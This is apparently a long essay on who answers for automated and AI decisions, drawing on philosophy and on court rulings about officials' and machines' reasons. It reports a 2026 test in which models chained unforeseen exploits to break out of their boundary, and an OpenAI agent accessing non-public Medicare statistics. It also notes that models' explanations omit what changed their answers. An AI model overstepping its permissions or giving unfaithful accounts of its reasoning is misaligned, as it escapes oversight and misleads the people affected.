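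Designers could supply some of these things. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which is about systems of interacting software agents, treats answerability and log-keeping as norms that designers might write down formally, along with norms for choosing sanctions and remedies. Of these, logs are the easiest to supply. A sanction works on a company because people in it care what happens to it, and it is unclear what would play that role in a model.

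Fenoglio reaches a similar conclusion about a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test, models pursuing a narrow goal chained together software exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their set boundary. Fenoglio argues that people lost control of the models for a time but did not pass accountability to them. People had set the goal and the permissions, and human institutions detected the breach, contained it and answered for it. This fairly describes who answers now, but it does not show that no other arrangement is possible.

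### Blaming and managing

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher Peter Strawson distinguished resentment, gratitude and indignation, which respond to the attitudes people show us or others in what they do, from an "objective" attitude, in which we regard someone as a case to manage, treat or train. If a stranger treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only if he did it out of contempt.

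Strawson noticed that we give up resentment for two kinds of reason. Sometimes we learn that the person meant no harm, as when the claimant discovers that her report was stuck in the scanning queue. She forgives this refusal but still expects the officer to act in good faith. In other cases, such as with a small child or a person in the grip of a severe delusion, we decide that someone is incapable of ordinary relationships, perhaps only for now, and we stop demanding good faith from them at all.

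When the model wrongly refuses a claim, the agency manages it by reporting a fault and having the contractor adjust the parameters. By contrast, a supervisor who tells the officer why her refusal was unfair expects her to see the point and change for that reason. But the distinction is less clear than it looks. A claimant could explain to a chatbot why its refusal was unfair, and it might apologise and reverse the decision. Whether it then saw the point is the question that divided the two sides over the first-person standpoint. An agency can also manage its officers as if they were machines, by adjusting their caseloads and bonuses until the refusal rate looks right. The officers could reasonably object that nobody had asked for their view, and it is doubtful that a present-day model has any such complaint.

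Strawson's idea also implies that people cannot make a system answerable just by blaming it. Surveys show that some people already blame AI systems, and more may do so in future. But an exhausted parent can resent a newborn for crying, and that resentment is misplaced however many parents feel it. Resentment would be equally misplaced towards a model that could not respond to it.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask who may judge others. They use the term "role-reversibility" for the requirement that judges be open to judgement themselves. Trial by jury is a familiar example, because a juror could one day be the defendant. A model with authority over benefit claims would not meet the requirement, even if it decided every claim better than any officer, because it could never need the benefit or stand before the tribunal.

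One objection is that human roles often reverse only in theory, since a wealthy judge will probably never face eviction. Still, the same law applies to her, and she could lose her money. Group agents are a harder problem because they fail the test in part. A company can be a defendant, but it cannot have a spinal injury. If role-reversibility matters for such decisions, the institution must do more than answer for them. Some of the people who judge on its behalf must be people who could have been in the claimant's place. The argument would therefore keep the model from making the final decision, but it gives no reason to stop an officer from using the model to sort documents.

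### Three conditions for a responsible judgement

Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, asks what people must be able to do with a judgement once others rely on it, and sets aside whether machines can be responsible. Jing writes about humanities scholarship, where a polished article may win acceptance before anyone can say who stands behind its argument. Jing's three core conditions also apply naturally to official decisions: the judgement must be attributable to someone, its reasons must be possible to state, and counterexamples must be able to change it.

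Jing says that a signature, a project name or a model name is not enough to meet the first condition, because readers must be able to tell who advanced the judgement and maintains it. This can be an individual, a team or an institution. It can also be a group of people working with a model, provided they make the division of labour clear. In the benefits case, the contractor trained the model, a manager set the confidence threshold for refusals, and an officer sent the letter. The words "Automated assessment service" at the foot of the letter do not tell the claimant which of them will defend the refusal. The agency could meet the condition by naming a unit that will defend it.

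For the second condition, Jing asks that whoever bears responsibility be able to say which materials and versions the judgement used, what each piece of evidence contributed, how the conclusion follows, and which important alternatives were rejected. They need not disclose every private note. The model can write an account of all this, but in experiments such accounts often left out something that had changed the answer. The agency would have to rerun the file and check the model's account against the results before vouching for it.

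Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, in work first posted in 2024, write that people cannot faithfully explain a language model's outputs or contest them effectively enough to correct mistakes. They propose having the model first set out a structure of arguments, then basing the decision on formal reasoning about that structure. In the benefits case, one argument might be that there is no specialist's report, and another that the claimant had a good excuse for not getting one. If the claimant defeats the first argument, anyone can work out how this affects the result. This method lets people inspect the step from the arguments to the decision, but someone still has to find out why the model produced those arguments and left others out.

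It is easy to appear to meet the third condition without meeting it. Jing warns that an institution's responsiveness is a formality if it only collects objections that can never affect the conclusion. A telephone line that only records complaints about the model would fail for that reason. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would also fail, because it responds to a baseless objection as readily as to a specialist's report. The condition should therefore require that the judgement change in response to relevant counterexamples but not irrelevant ones. An auditor could test this by resubmitting the same file several times, including once with the missing report and once with an angry letter that contains no new facts.

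Changing a decision is also different from changing the standard behind it. If the claimant shows that her family doctor's letter contains everything a specialist would have said, an officer may reverse the refusal and stop insisting on specialists' reports in similar cases. If a model reverses the refusal, that does not by itself change how it decides the next claimant's case.

Jing adds two conditions that make responsibility effective in practice. Somebody must be able to downgrade or withdraw the conclusion, and a person or an identifiable structure must bear the consequences. The model alone meets neither, since it cannot recall a letter or pay arrears. The agency can do both, so together they could satisfy all five conditions. An officer working alone under a secret instruction to cut approvals could fail several of them, because she could not state the real reason for a refusal and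 nothing the claimant sent would change her decision.

Jing's comparison with old software suggests that an agency is most likely to fail by losing its experienced staff. A program may run for years after the last person who could explain it or safely change it has left. Likewise, if the benefits agency loses its experienced officers, it may still have a named unit to answer letters, but nobody there will be able to explain why the model refused a claim or know enough to overrule it.

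## What courts and statutes ask of human and machine reasons

Jing sets out what people should be able to do with a judgement that others rely on. Courts and legislatures have had to decide how much of this to enforce. They often enforce little of it for human decision-makers, and some of their rules exist to stop anyone from finding out a decision-maker's actual reasons.

Rulings and statutes are good evidence of what a system of accountability requires, but they are weak evidence about minds. A court may refuse to ask what an official was thinking because her answer would be unreliable, the questioning would take up her time, or fear of being questioned would distort her decisions. These reasons don't show whether her mind differs in kind from a model. Lawmakers also set different rules for things that differ only in degree, such as small and large lorries.

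### What officials and jurors need not reveal

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, and the trial court let their lawyers question the Secretary in person about how he had reached his decision, including how closely he had studied the record and how far he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this questioning. It reasoned that litigants cannot question a judge about how he arrived at a judgment, and that an official whose work resembles a judge's should have the same protection.

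In a 1971 case about a road through a park in Memphis, the Court set out when the protection does not apply. Officials may have to explain themselves in person if they made no formal findings. If they did make findings at the time, they have to do so only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

Under this rule, the warehouse worker could argue that "insufficient medical evidence" does not fit her file or the benefit rules. Her lawyer could not ordinarily ask the officer whether a cheerful voice on the telephone had decided the claim. This limit may hurt her less than it seems, since people in experiments often failed to notice such influences and would have sincerely denied them. But the Court's reason for the rule was to protect the independence of decision-makers, not any doubt about their self-knowledge.

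Jurors have even more protection. An American criminal jury ordinarily gives no reasons for its verdict, and jurors may not testify about their deliberations in order to overturn it. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this rule even though jurors had reportedly drunk alcohol at lunch, taken drugs and slept through parts of the trial.

The Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). A jury had convicted Miguel Peña-Rodriguez of harassing two teenage sisters and of unlawful sexual contact. Two jurors then told his lawyer that another juror, a former police officer, had argued that Peña-Rodriguez was guilty because he was Mexican and Mexican men take whatever they want. The Court held that a judge must be able to consider such evidence when a juror has made a clear statement that tends to show racial prejudice was a significant motive for that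 juror's vote to convict.

A juror who holds the same prejudice but never voices it gives the court nothing to investigate, so the ruling does not make verdicts transparent. Courts regard this one motive as so damaging that they will examine it, but only if someone has already said it aloud. The ruling leaves the drunken jurors' verdict in place.

### A reason that was not the real one

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw the American census, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Department of Justice did so only after Ross himself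 had approached the Attorney General.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the decision to add a citizenship question to the census back to the department because the stated reason seemed contrived. The Court also held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have supported adding the question, so the same decision might have survived if it had been explained honestly. Four of the nine justices disagreed with sending the decision back on that ground. Justice Thomas, one of the four, objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation.

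The ruling does not overturn *Morgan*. The Supreme Court had earlier blocked an attempt to question Ross under oath, so the evidence came from emails, memos and other officials. The justices could compare what the department said with what it had done, without needing Ross to introspect. They added that a stated reason may stand even if an official had other, unstated reasons. In the terms Luo and colleagues apply to language models, the Court usually tolerates incomplete explanations but rejected this one as unsound.

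The warehouse worker will rarely have evidence like this, because an officer swayed by a telephone call does not usually write to her colleagues asking for a better reason to give for her decision.

### Explaining a score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It rated Loomis a high risk. The company that made the program regarded its scoring method as a trade secret and would not disclose it. Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score without being able to examine how it was calculated.

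The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to Chesterman's *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the trial judge had ruled out probation because of his risk score, but the higher court found that other factors independently supported the sentence and that the score was "not determinative". It also required that such scores come with a written warning to judges that the method is secret and its accuracy limited.

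This is a weaker demand than the one in the census case. If the score led the judge to rule out probation, showing that other factors would have justified the same sentence does not show what produced it. The warning is also of limited use to a defendant, because it cautions the judge about the score but does not identify which of the defendant's answers raised it.

*Loomis* reveals little about opacity that no one can remove, because Loomis's complaint was about secrecy. The Wisconsin court could have dealt with that by making the company explain the program in private, as courts do with other trade secrets. Chesterman, who divides opacity much as Burrell does, thinks secrecy and technical difficulty pose no new problem for the law, since a court can order disclosure or call an expert.

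The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in case C-203/22 (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit inadequate. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result.

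If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. It cannot simply refuse to disclose the information, as the makers of COMPAS did.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, and the suggested method resembles the reruns researchers use on models. The benefits agency could tell the warehouse worker that the model would have approved her claim if her file had included a specialist's report. To say this truthfully, it would have to rerun the file with one added. She would also want to know whether a different postcode would have changed the result, but an agency that chooses which variations to report may not disclose that one.

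Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that are not fully automated. If a decision seriously affects someone and is based on one of several listed types of high-risk AI system, that person may demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits, so the right would cover a refusal that an officer signed on the system's advice.

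The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for this right. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month, and the new date for the listed types is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on it before the later date.

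These European rules and *Morgan* come from different legal systems, and European officials often have to give reasons too, so comparing them doesn't show that the law always requires more of machines. A comparison within a single institution is fairer. The judges who decided C-203/22 gave full written reasons for their ruling. But they deliberated in secret, as the Court's statute requires, and published no dissents, so nobody can find out how each of them voted or what persuaded any who first disagreed. The customer is entitled to know more about how a company scored her credit than about how the Court reached its decision on her rights.

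### A judge who consulted ChatGPT

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, confirmed on appeal that a health insurer had to provide treatment for an autistic boy without charging his family certain fees. The judge's ruling included questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from therapy fees.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found that the judge had not violated the right to a fair process, because ChatGPT had not replaced him. He had reached his decision and given reasons for it before he used the tool. The Court accepted that judges may use such systems for support if they disclose this, check the output and do not let it replace their own reasoning.

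A reason found after a decision is usually suspect because it did not produce the decision. Here, that same fact saved the ruling, because the Court was asking who had decided the case, and a reason found afterwards could not have made the decision for the judge. It could still mislead readers about why the family had won, but the judge had labelled it clearly.

The weak point is the evidence that the judge decided before he consulted ChatGPT. In his ruling, he presented ChatGPT's answers as extending the arguments for a decision he had already made. But he might have written the same thing, perhaps sincerely, if he had asked ChatGPT first and been persuaded by its answers.

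Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, mentions a similar episode in England. Lord Justice Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the result in a judgment. He explained that he knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph. A judge who already knows the law can recognise a bad summary, but one who uses ChatGPT because she does not know the law is less able to check its output.

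### The right result for the right rationale

The Colombian ruling assumes that a model must not replace a judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that this holds however accurate the model is. He claims that in any legal system worth having, judges must reach the right result on the basis of the right rationale, and that AI cannot do this even if it always reaches the right result.

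Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that knows the statistical patterns in a large body of texts and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. The ruling contains the same excellent legal reasons the judge would have given, but the monster produced it because patterns of characters in other documents made this text likely. He thinks that if Tom learns this, he can reasonably dismiss the ruling and keep his money, because facts about characters in documents are not the right sort of thing to justify making him pay.

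The standard is low, since a judge must try to justify the result but need not succeed. Even a judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because "there is a rule that says so" is an attempt at justification. The standard also does not apply to everyone. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, since we expect a forecast to rest on correlations.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its rulings, even if those reasons don't explain how it reached them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a bystander could supply such reasons afterwards. In many disputes, several outcomes would be defensible. One of them is right partly because the court reached it by a process that people had good grounds to accept in advance, and one of those grounds is that the court decides on the basis of reasons. A human judge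 could instead reconsider every case from the beginning, but that would make the AI judge redundant.

This reply is persuasive against a system that works like the monster, but it is less clear that AI systems must work that way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that all relevant AI decides by correlation and that no advance can change this. He infers what a model does with a file from how developers built it, as Sarma does in the argument about optimisation. But he also warns against confusing a judge's reasoning with the brain processes underneath it, and a defender of AI can make the same distinction. Even if correlations in old texts set the model's parameters, the computation those parameters carry out may include applying a rule.

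Suppose the benefits model reads the agency's rules together with each file. It refuses claims that lack the specialist's report the rules require, but approves the same claims when someone deletes that requirement. The requirement therefore helped produce the refusals. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to explain why this falls short of the mechanical rule-following he accepts from a judge. He could say that the rule only caused the model's output and was never the model's reason for it, but that would reopen the dispute about the first-person standpoint, which he hopes to avoid.

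He also considers the objection that judges do not know their own reasons. He first answers that this would discredit human courts without supporting artificial ones, which seems right. He adds that the objection is exaggerated, since experience shows that people can tell much better outcomes from much worse ones in advance. But a judge could recognise the better outcome and still be wrong about why she chose it.

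Juries trouble him more, because they deliberate in secret and each juror may have voted for a different reason. One possible answer is that juries settle questions of fact, for which correlations may be good enough, though he would then have to accept artificial jurors. Another is that each juror has a rationale even if the jury as a whole has none. He is not sure either answer works, and concedes that his argument may apply only to trials without juries.

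### When an honest judge is unsure

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that even conscientious human judges often cannot give the kind of explanation that critics demand from machines. Cox says these critics want "explanatory alignment", which is close to what we have called faithfulness. Cox assumes that the judge knows exactly what she is doing, setting aside others' claims that judges fall short because they are biased or because brains are black boxes.

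The trouble comes from *normative uncertainty*, not knowing what one ought to do even when the facts are clear. In Cox's example, an empty self-driving car is about to hit a crowd. A bystander, Turner, hacks into it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, who sues her. On one view of the law, the emergency is a complete defence. On another, it is no defence for someone who used another person's body as a mere means of saving others. The judge finds the two views equally plausible. Under either view, the case is easy and a mistake would be serious.

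With nothing to choose between them, Cox says, the judge may rationally toss a coin. But what should the written ruling say?

| Ruling | If the first view is correct | If the second view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Turner wins, because the emergency is a complete defence | right | obviously wrong |
| The cyclist wins, because Turner used the cyclist as a means | obviously wrong | right |
| Turner wins, because the case is hard and the coin favoured her | obviously wrong | obviously wrong |

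The third ruling is the only candid one, but also the only one certain to be wrong. So a judge who wants to do the right thing will issue one of the others and not mention the coin. Cox argues that the same thing happens when a judge leans towards one view, or when she settles her doubts by a more respectable method. For example, she might ask which side could better bear the loss, but neither view of the law says that the richer party should lose.

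In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge who, among other misconduct, had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. The case is consistent with Cox's point that a rational judge would not admit to doing this, but it suggests that people would regard the concealment as a wrong done to them rather than a normal limit on explanation.

Cox's judge is also opaque in a different way from a complex model, because she knows how she decided and conceals it. An appeal court could learn everything it needed from a clerk who saw the coin. But engineers who search a model for the cause of a refusal may not find it even if nobody is hiding anything. Cox shows that courts accept unfaithful explanations from good judges, which undermines the claim that only people can supply faithful ones. It does not show that people and models are equally opaque.

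The argument also seems to fit some cases better than others. If a judge is 80 per cent sure that the emergency is a defence, and rules for Turner on that ground without mentioning her doubts, her explanation is incomplete rather than invented, because her stated reason did influence her. Judges sometimes admit such doubts, as Cox accepts, though doing so weakens the ruling. Justice Potter Stewart came to regret writing that he knew hard-core pornography when he saw it.

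#### Why the same uncertainty counts against machines

People who favour automated decisions often argue that people have a right to the better decision, not to a human one. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has similarly defended a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Cox replies that a right to the better decision is of little help if nobody is sure what "better" means. Designers usually handle this uncertainty by choosing the most plausible view and building it into the system.

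That can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the tribunal must decide whether the warehouse worker had a reasonable excuse for not sending a specialist's report, when the nearest clinic was four hours away and travelling hurt her. The law might let the tribunal decide either way, or it might require the tribunal to accept her excuse. The designers think the first view is slightly more likely. Only accepting the excuse is lawful on both views, but a model that follows only the favoured view might still reject it.

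The other mistake is to ignore the stakes. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent sure that a strict reading of the law is correct, and that on this reading accepting a poor excuse does 1 unit of harm. They give a 10 per cent chance to a more lenient reading, on which turning away a disabled woman because of a journey she could not make does 50 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units from accepting the excuse and 0.1 × 50 = 5 units from rejecting it. A cautious judge might therefore accept the excuse even though she thinks it probably fails, whereas a model with the strict reading built in would always reject it.

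The 1 and the 50 are invented numbers. Cox acknowledges that there may be no way to assign real ones, because harm under two views of the law may not be measurable on the same scale, or on any scale.

Cox objects to fixing one answer in advance. This objection applies to people too, since a legislature that makes specialists' reports compulsory also imposes one view on every later case. It does not apply to every machine, because researchers are working on systems that remain uncertain about their goals and can answer "I don't know". Cox therefore asks how many cases a single choice should settle. A general rule is probably unavoidable for self-driving cars, because an emergency leaves no time to think. Courts, by contrast, may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time.

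Ebrahimi Afrouzi and Cox disagree about what we can expect from a good judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi asks that the decision rest on reasons that could justify it. Cox's judge fails even this modest test when she tosses the coin, because "it came up heads" justifies nothing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that she chose between two sets of legal reasons, while the syntax monster never considered any. That seems fair, but the difference then depends on what happened before the decision, which *Morgan* prevents litigants from asking about.

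### Whose reasons matter

Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi (2023) hold that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, the considerations that an official actually took into account. They reject a version of the equal-opacity argument on this ground. Nobody knows in biochemical detail how an officer's brain produced a refusal, but no tribunal wants to know that. It is common to ask people for their reasons, accept the answer and examine the decision in light of it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi conclude that humans are not black boxes in this respect, whereas an opaque AI system has no motivations to report.

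Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that biochemistry is irrelevant but deny that motivation matters. An official might decide for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes the decision lawful. They argue that a claimant is owed a good legal justification, and that if a system can supply one as well as a person can, it doesn't matter that the justification motivated nobody. They add that an official who explains a decision speaks for the institution and has to reconstruct the institution's reasons rather than disclose her own.

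The American cases support part of each position. *Morgan* fits Slosser and Olsen's view because it directs attention to the official findings and away from the Secretary's thoughts. But the census case does not fit their claim that only the quality of the justification counts. The Court thought the decision could have been justified, yet rejected it because the department had not acted on the reason it gave.

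Slosser and Olsen leave room for a compromise by saying that if motivation counts at all, it must be the institution's. The census ruling can be read that way, because the justices compared the department's stated reason with its conduct over many months and did not examine Ross's private feelings. An institution can therefore give a false reason for what it did, and a court can discover this from the institution's records.

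If so, the benefits agency cannot satisfy the law merely by attaching a good justification to whatever the model produces, because the model is part of its decision-making process. If the model refused the claim because of a postcode, so did the agency, and "insufficient medical evidence" is not the agency's reason even if it is a good one. On this reading, the agency must know what its own process responds to, but the model need not have motives. Records of reruns could give a court evidence of what the process responds to, as the emails did in the census case. No court has to accept this reading, but it would let judges ask an agency the same question whether it used officers or a model.

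Slosser and Olsen also suggest that opaque AI may sometimes be preferable to opaque people, who tend to invent flattering explanations of what they did. They note that this tendency is one reason legal systems require officials to give reasons that others can review. The experiments on language models make the preference hard to justify in general, since models also give explanations that leave out what changed their answers.

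### Whether AI can write law

Avery argues that AI in law raises a further problem, which no amount of transparency would solve. He calls bias, inaccuracy and opacity the "easy" problems because we can imagine what a solution would look like, even though they are hard in practice. The "hard" problem is whether a ruling written by an AI system could have the authority of law, even if it matched a human judge's ruling word for word. He borrows the terms from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used them about consciousness.

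Avery argues that law depends on people deliberating together. He follows the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for whom a fair hearing means that another person hears you and answers your arguments in good faith. Avery gives the example of a woman who contests a fine in court. A system might process her statement and apply the rules perfectly, but nobody would have listened to her, and nobody would stand behind the result. He also argues, relying largely on Davis, that judging requires a first-person perspective.

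Avery accepts that people are opaque too, but points out that legal institutions are built to expose reasoning through open hearings, written opinions and argument between opposing sides. This is true of the reasoning people present in public, but the same institutions hide how jurors reached a verdict and stop lawyers from questioning officials about their thoughts. The institutions expose reasons that others can attack, and they could do the same with reasons drafted by a model if a person or agency had to defend them.

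Avery's third argument is empirical. He asked people to assess a court ruling on the use of a public park. Everyone read the same text, but he told some that the court had worked alone, others that it had used AI for research, and others that AI had done both the research and the drafting. When AI had done both, participants thought the ruling had less moral authority, was less able to influence people's moral views, and was less representative of what society accepts. Using AI only for research had a smaller effect in the same direction, and a parallel experiment on legislation gave similar results.

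Because the text never changed, the experiment shows that people care about who wrote a ruling. Avery notes that there are few such studies and that they rely on surveys with modest samples. He also considers the objection that courts already use AI without any visible collapse of trust, and answers that much of this use is recent or hidden from the public.

The results don't show whether the participants were right. Avery suggests that something which fails to evoke the usual response may not be the real thing, and compares law to an apple that no longer strikes anyone as food. But people have also withheld respect from rulings because the judge was a woman or belonged to a minority, and those rulings were still law. The participants' reaction might also fade as people get used to AI, in which case the authority of identical texts would depend on when people read them.

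Colombia's Constitutional Court tells judges to disclose their use of AI, but Avery's participants thought less of a ruling even when AI had only helped with the research. A judge who cares about her court's authority therefore has a reason not to disclose it, and rules like the one in *Morgan* would make it hard for anyone to find out by asking her.

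## People and companies that answer for decisions they did not make

A judge who signs a ruling must answer for all of it, including any paragraph that ChatGPT wrote. Institutions assigned this kind of symbolic responsibility, which comes with an office or a signature, long before they had AI.

By convention, British ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, although they see only a tiny fraction of it. In the textbook case, the Minister of Agriculture, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned in 1954 over Crichel Down, farmland that the state had taken for bombing practice. An inquiry had criticised how his officials dealt with the former owner's family, who wanted to buy it back. The Home Secretary told Parliament that a minister need not defend officials' actions that he did not know about and disapproves of, but must still explain what went wrong. Historians have since argued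 that Dugdale had approved much of what his officials did, which would mean that he was answering partly for his own decisions.

Companies also hold people accountable for decisions they did not make. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* cites Boeing, two of whose 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He had not designed the flight-control software involved in both crashes, but he was in charge when Boeing kept the aircraft flying after the first one.

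### Is symbolic responsibility real?

These cases support an objection to treating people and machines differently. If we often hold people responsible for things they neither chose nor understood, their responsibility looks ceremonial, and a machine could fill the same role. The benefits agency could print the model's name on every refusal letter and delete the model after a scandal. On this view, the model's responsibility would be as real as the minister's.

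The usual reply is that a person can still answer for a decision she did not make. Parliament can question a minister, and if she does not know the answer, she can order her officials to find out. The risk of losing her job gives her a reason to monitor the department before anything goes wrong. She can also apologise and order staff to repair the damage. A model can produce an apology and answer questions, but it has no career to lose and no authority over the agency's staff.

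Boeing meets only part of this description. Members of Congress questioned Muilenburg, he apologised to the victims' families, and he lost his job, though he left with tens of millions of dollars in shares and pension benefits. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Boeing's quality and safety failures persisted. In 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in mid-flight, and another chief executive left. Dismissal may even make repair harder, because the person dismissed loses the authority needed to put things right.

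Sometimes none of these things happens. Suppose software prints an officer's name on letters she has never seen, the agency won't let claimants contact her, and her managers don't care how many of the letters are wrong. The objection is then largely correct, because her name on the letter helps the warehouse worker no more than the model's would. A tribunal could still summon the officer, and she could face discipline, whereas the model would have nothing to lose. That difference matters for designing institutions, but it does little for a claimant if nobody ever summons her.

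### The human signature

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 claim refusals over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged treatments that did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors could reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool, did not use AI, and helped to pay doctors faster for routine procedures.

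In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by customers against Cigna to continue. Their insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the customers alleged that Cigna left this decision to software. The judge thought that doing so would conflict with the plans' wording.

If Cigna's description of the software is right, anyone with the list could have explained why it flagged a claim. But a patient who asked one of the doctors for a medical reason would have been asking someone who had never looked at the file. A signature can therefore hide the fact that no human made a judgement, even when the machine is easy to understand.

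A more recent dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. But Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions. If so, people may have made every decision without being free to depart much from those predictions.

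In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about its internal AI review board. These documents could show more than the reviewers' own accounts of their thinking. A court needs to know how often reviewers overruled the AI tool, and what happened to them when they did, to judge whether their signatures reflect their own decisions.

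#### Operators who absorb the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is nominally in control of an automated system, can barely control it in practice, and takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where discussion of human error drew attention away from how the systems had presented information to their operators.

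*No One to Blame* (2026), which cites Elish, describes two ways accountability can fail. It can be spread over so many people that nobody has to answer, or it can fall on someone who cannot meaningfully bear it. The paper adds that some organisations benefit from this and do not want to change it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The official investigation also documented design decisions, a poor safety culture and gaps in regulation, but these received little attention afterwards, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The driver was at fault, so she was not a mere scapegoat, but she may have borne an unfair share of the blame.

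The minister and the safety driver both answer for more than they controlled, but the minister can change how her department works, while the driver could not redesign the car. Symbolic responsibility is therefore easier to defend when it falls on someone who can make changes. If the benefits agency has its most junior officers sign two hundred machine-written refusals a day, a tribunal that disciplines one of them for a bad letter will probably not change how the next two hundred are written.

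Some management scholars would stop looking for a culprit. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recommends "narrative responsibility", in which everyone involved reconstructs how a failure happened, as airlines do after accidents. This may well prevent the next failure, because people speak more freely when they don't expect punishment. But the article concedes that leaders who control the story could use it to hide who was accountable. A shared story also doesn't give the claimant anyone to appeal to.

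### A chatbot and an agent

Air Canada tried to pass responsibility from itself to its chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

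In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

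The tribunal did not need to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. It was enough that the airline had put the chatbot on its website and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. If the airline's argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim against the chatbot, which owned nothing. The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal may need to know very little about a model to award compensation.

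Moffatt got money but little explanation. In a more recent case, in Australia, OpenAI gave Parliament explanations and an apology but has so far faced no penalty. In June 2026 one of its agents gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said no personal health records were involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learned of the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

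At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began by apologising. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

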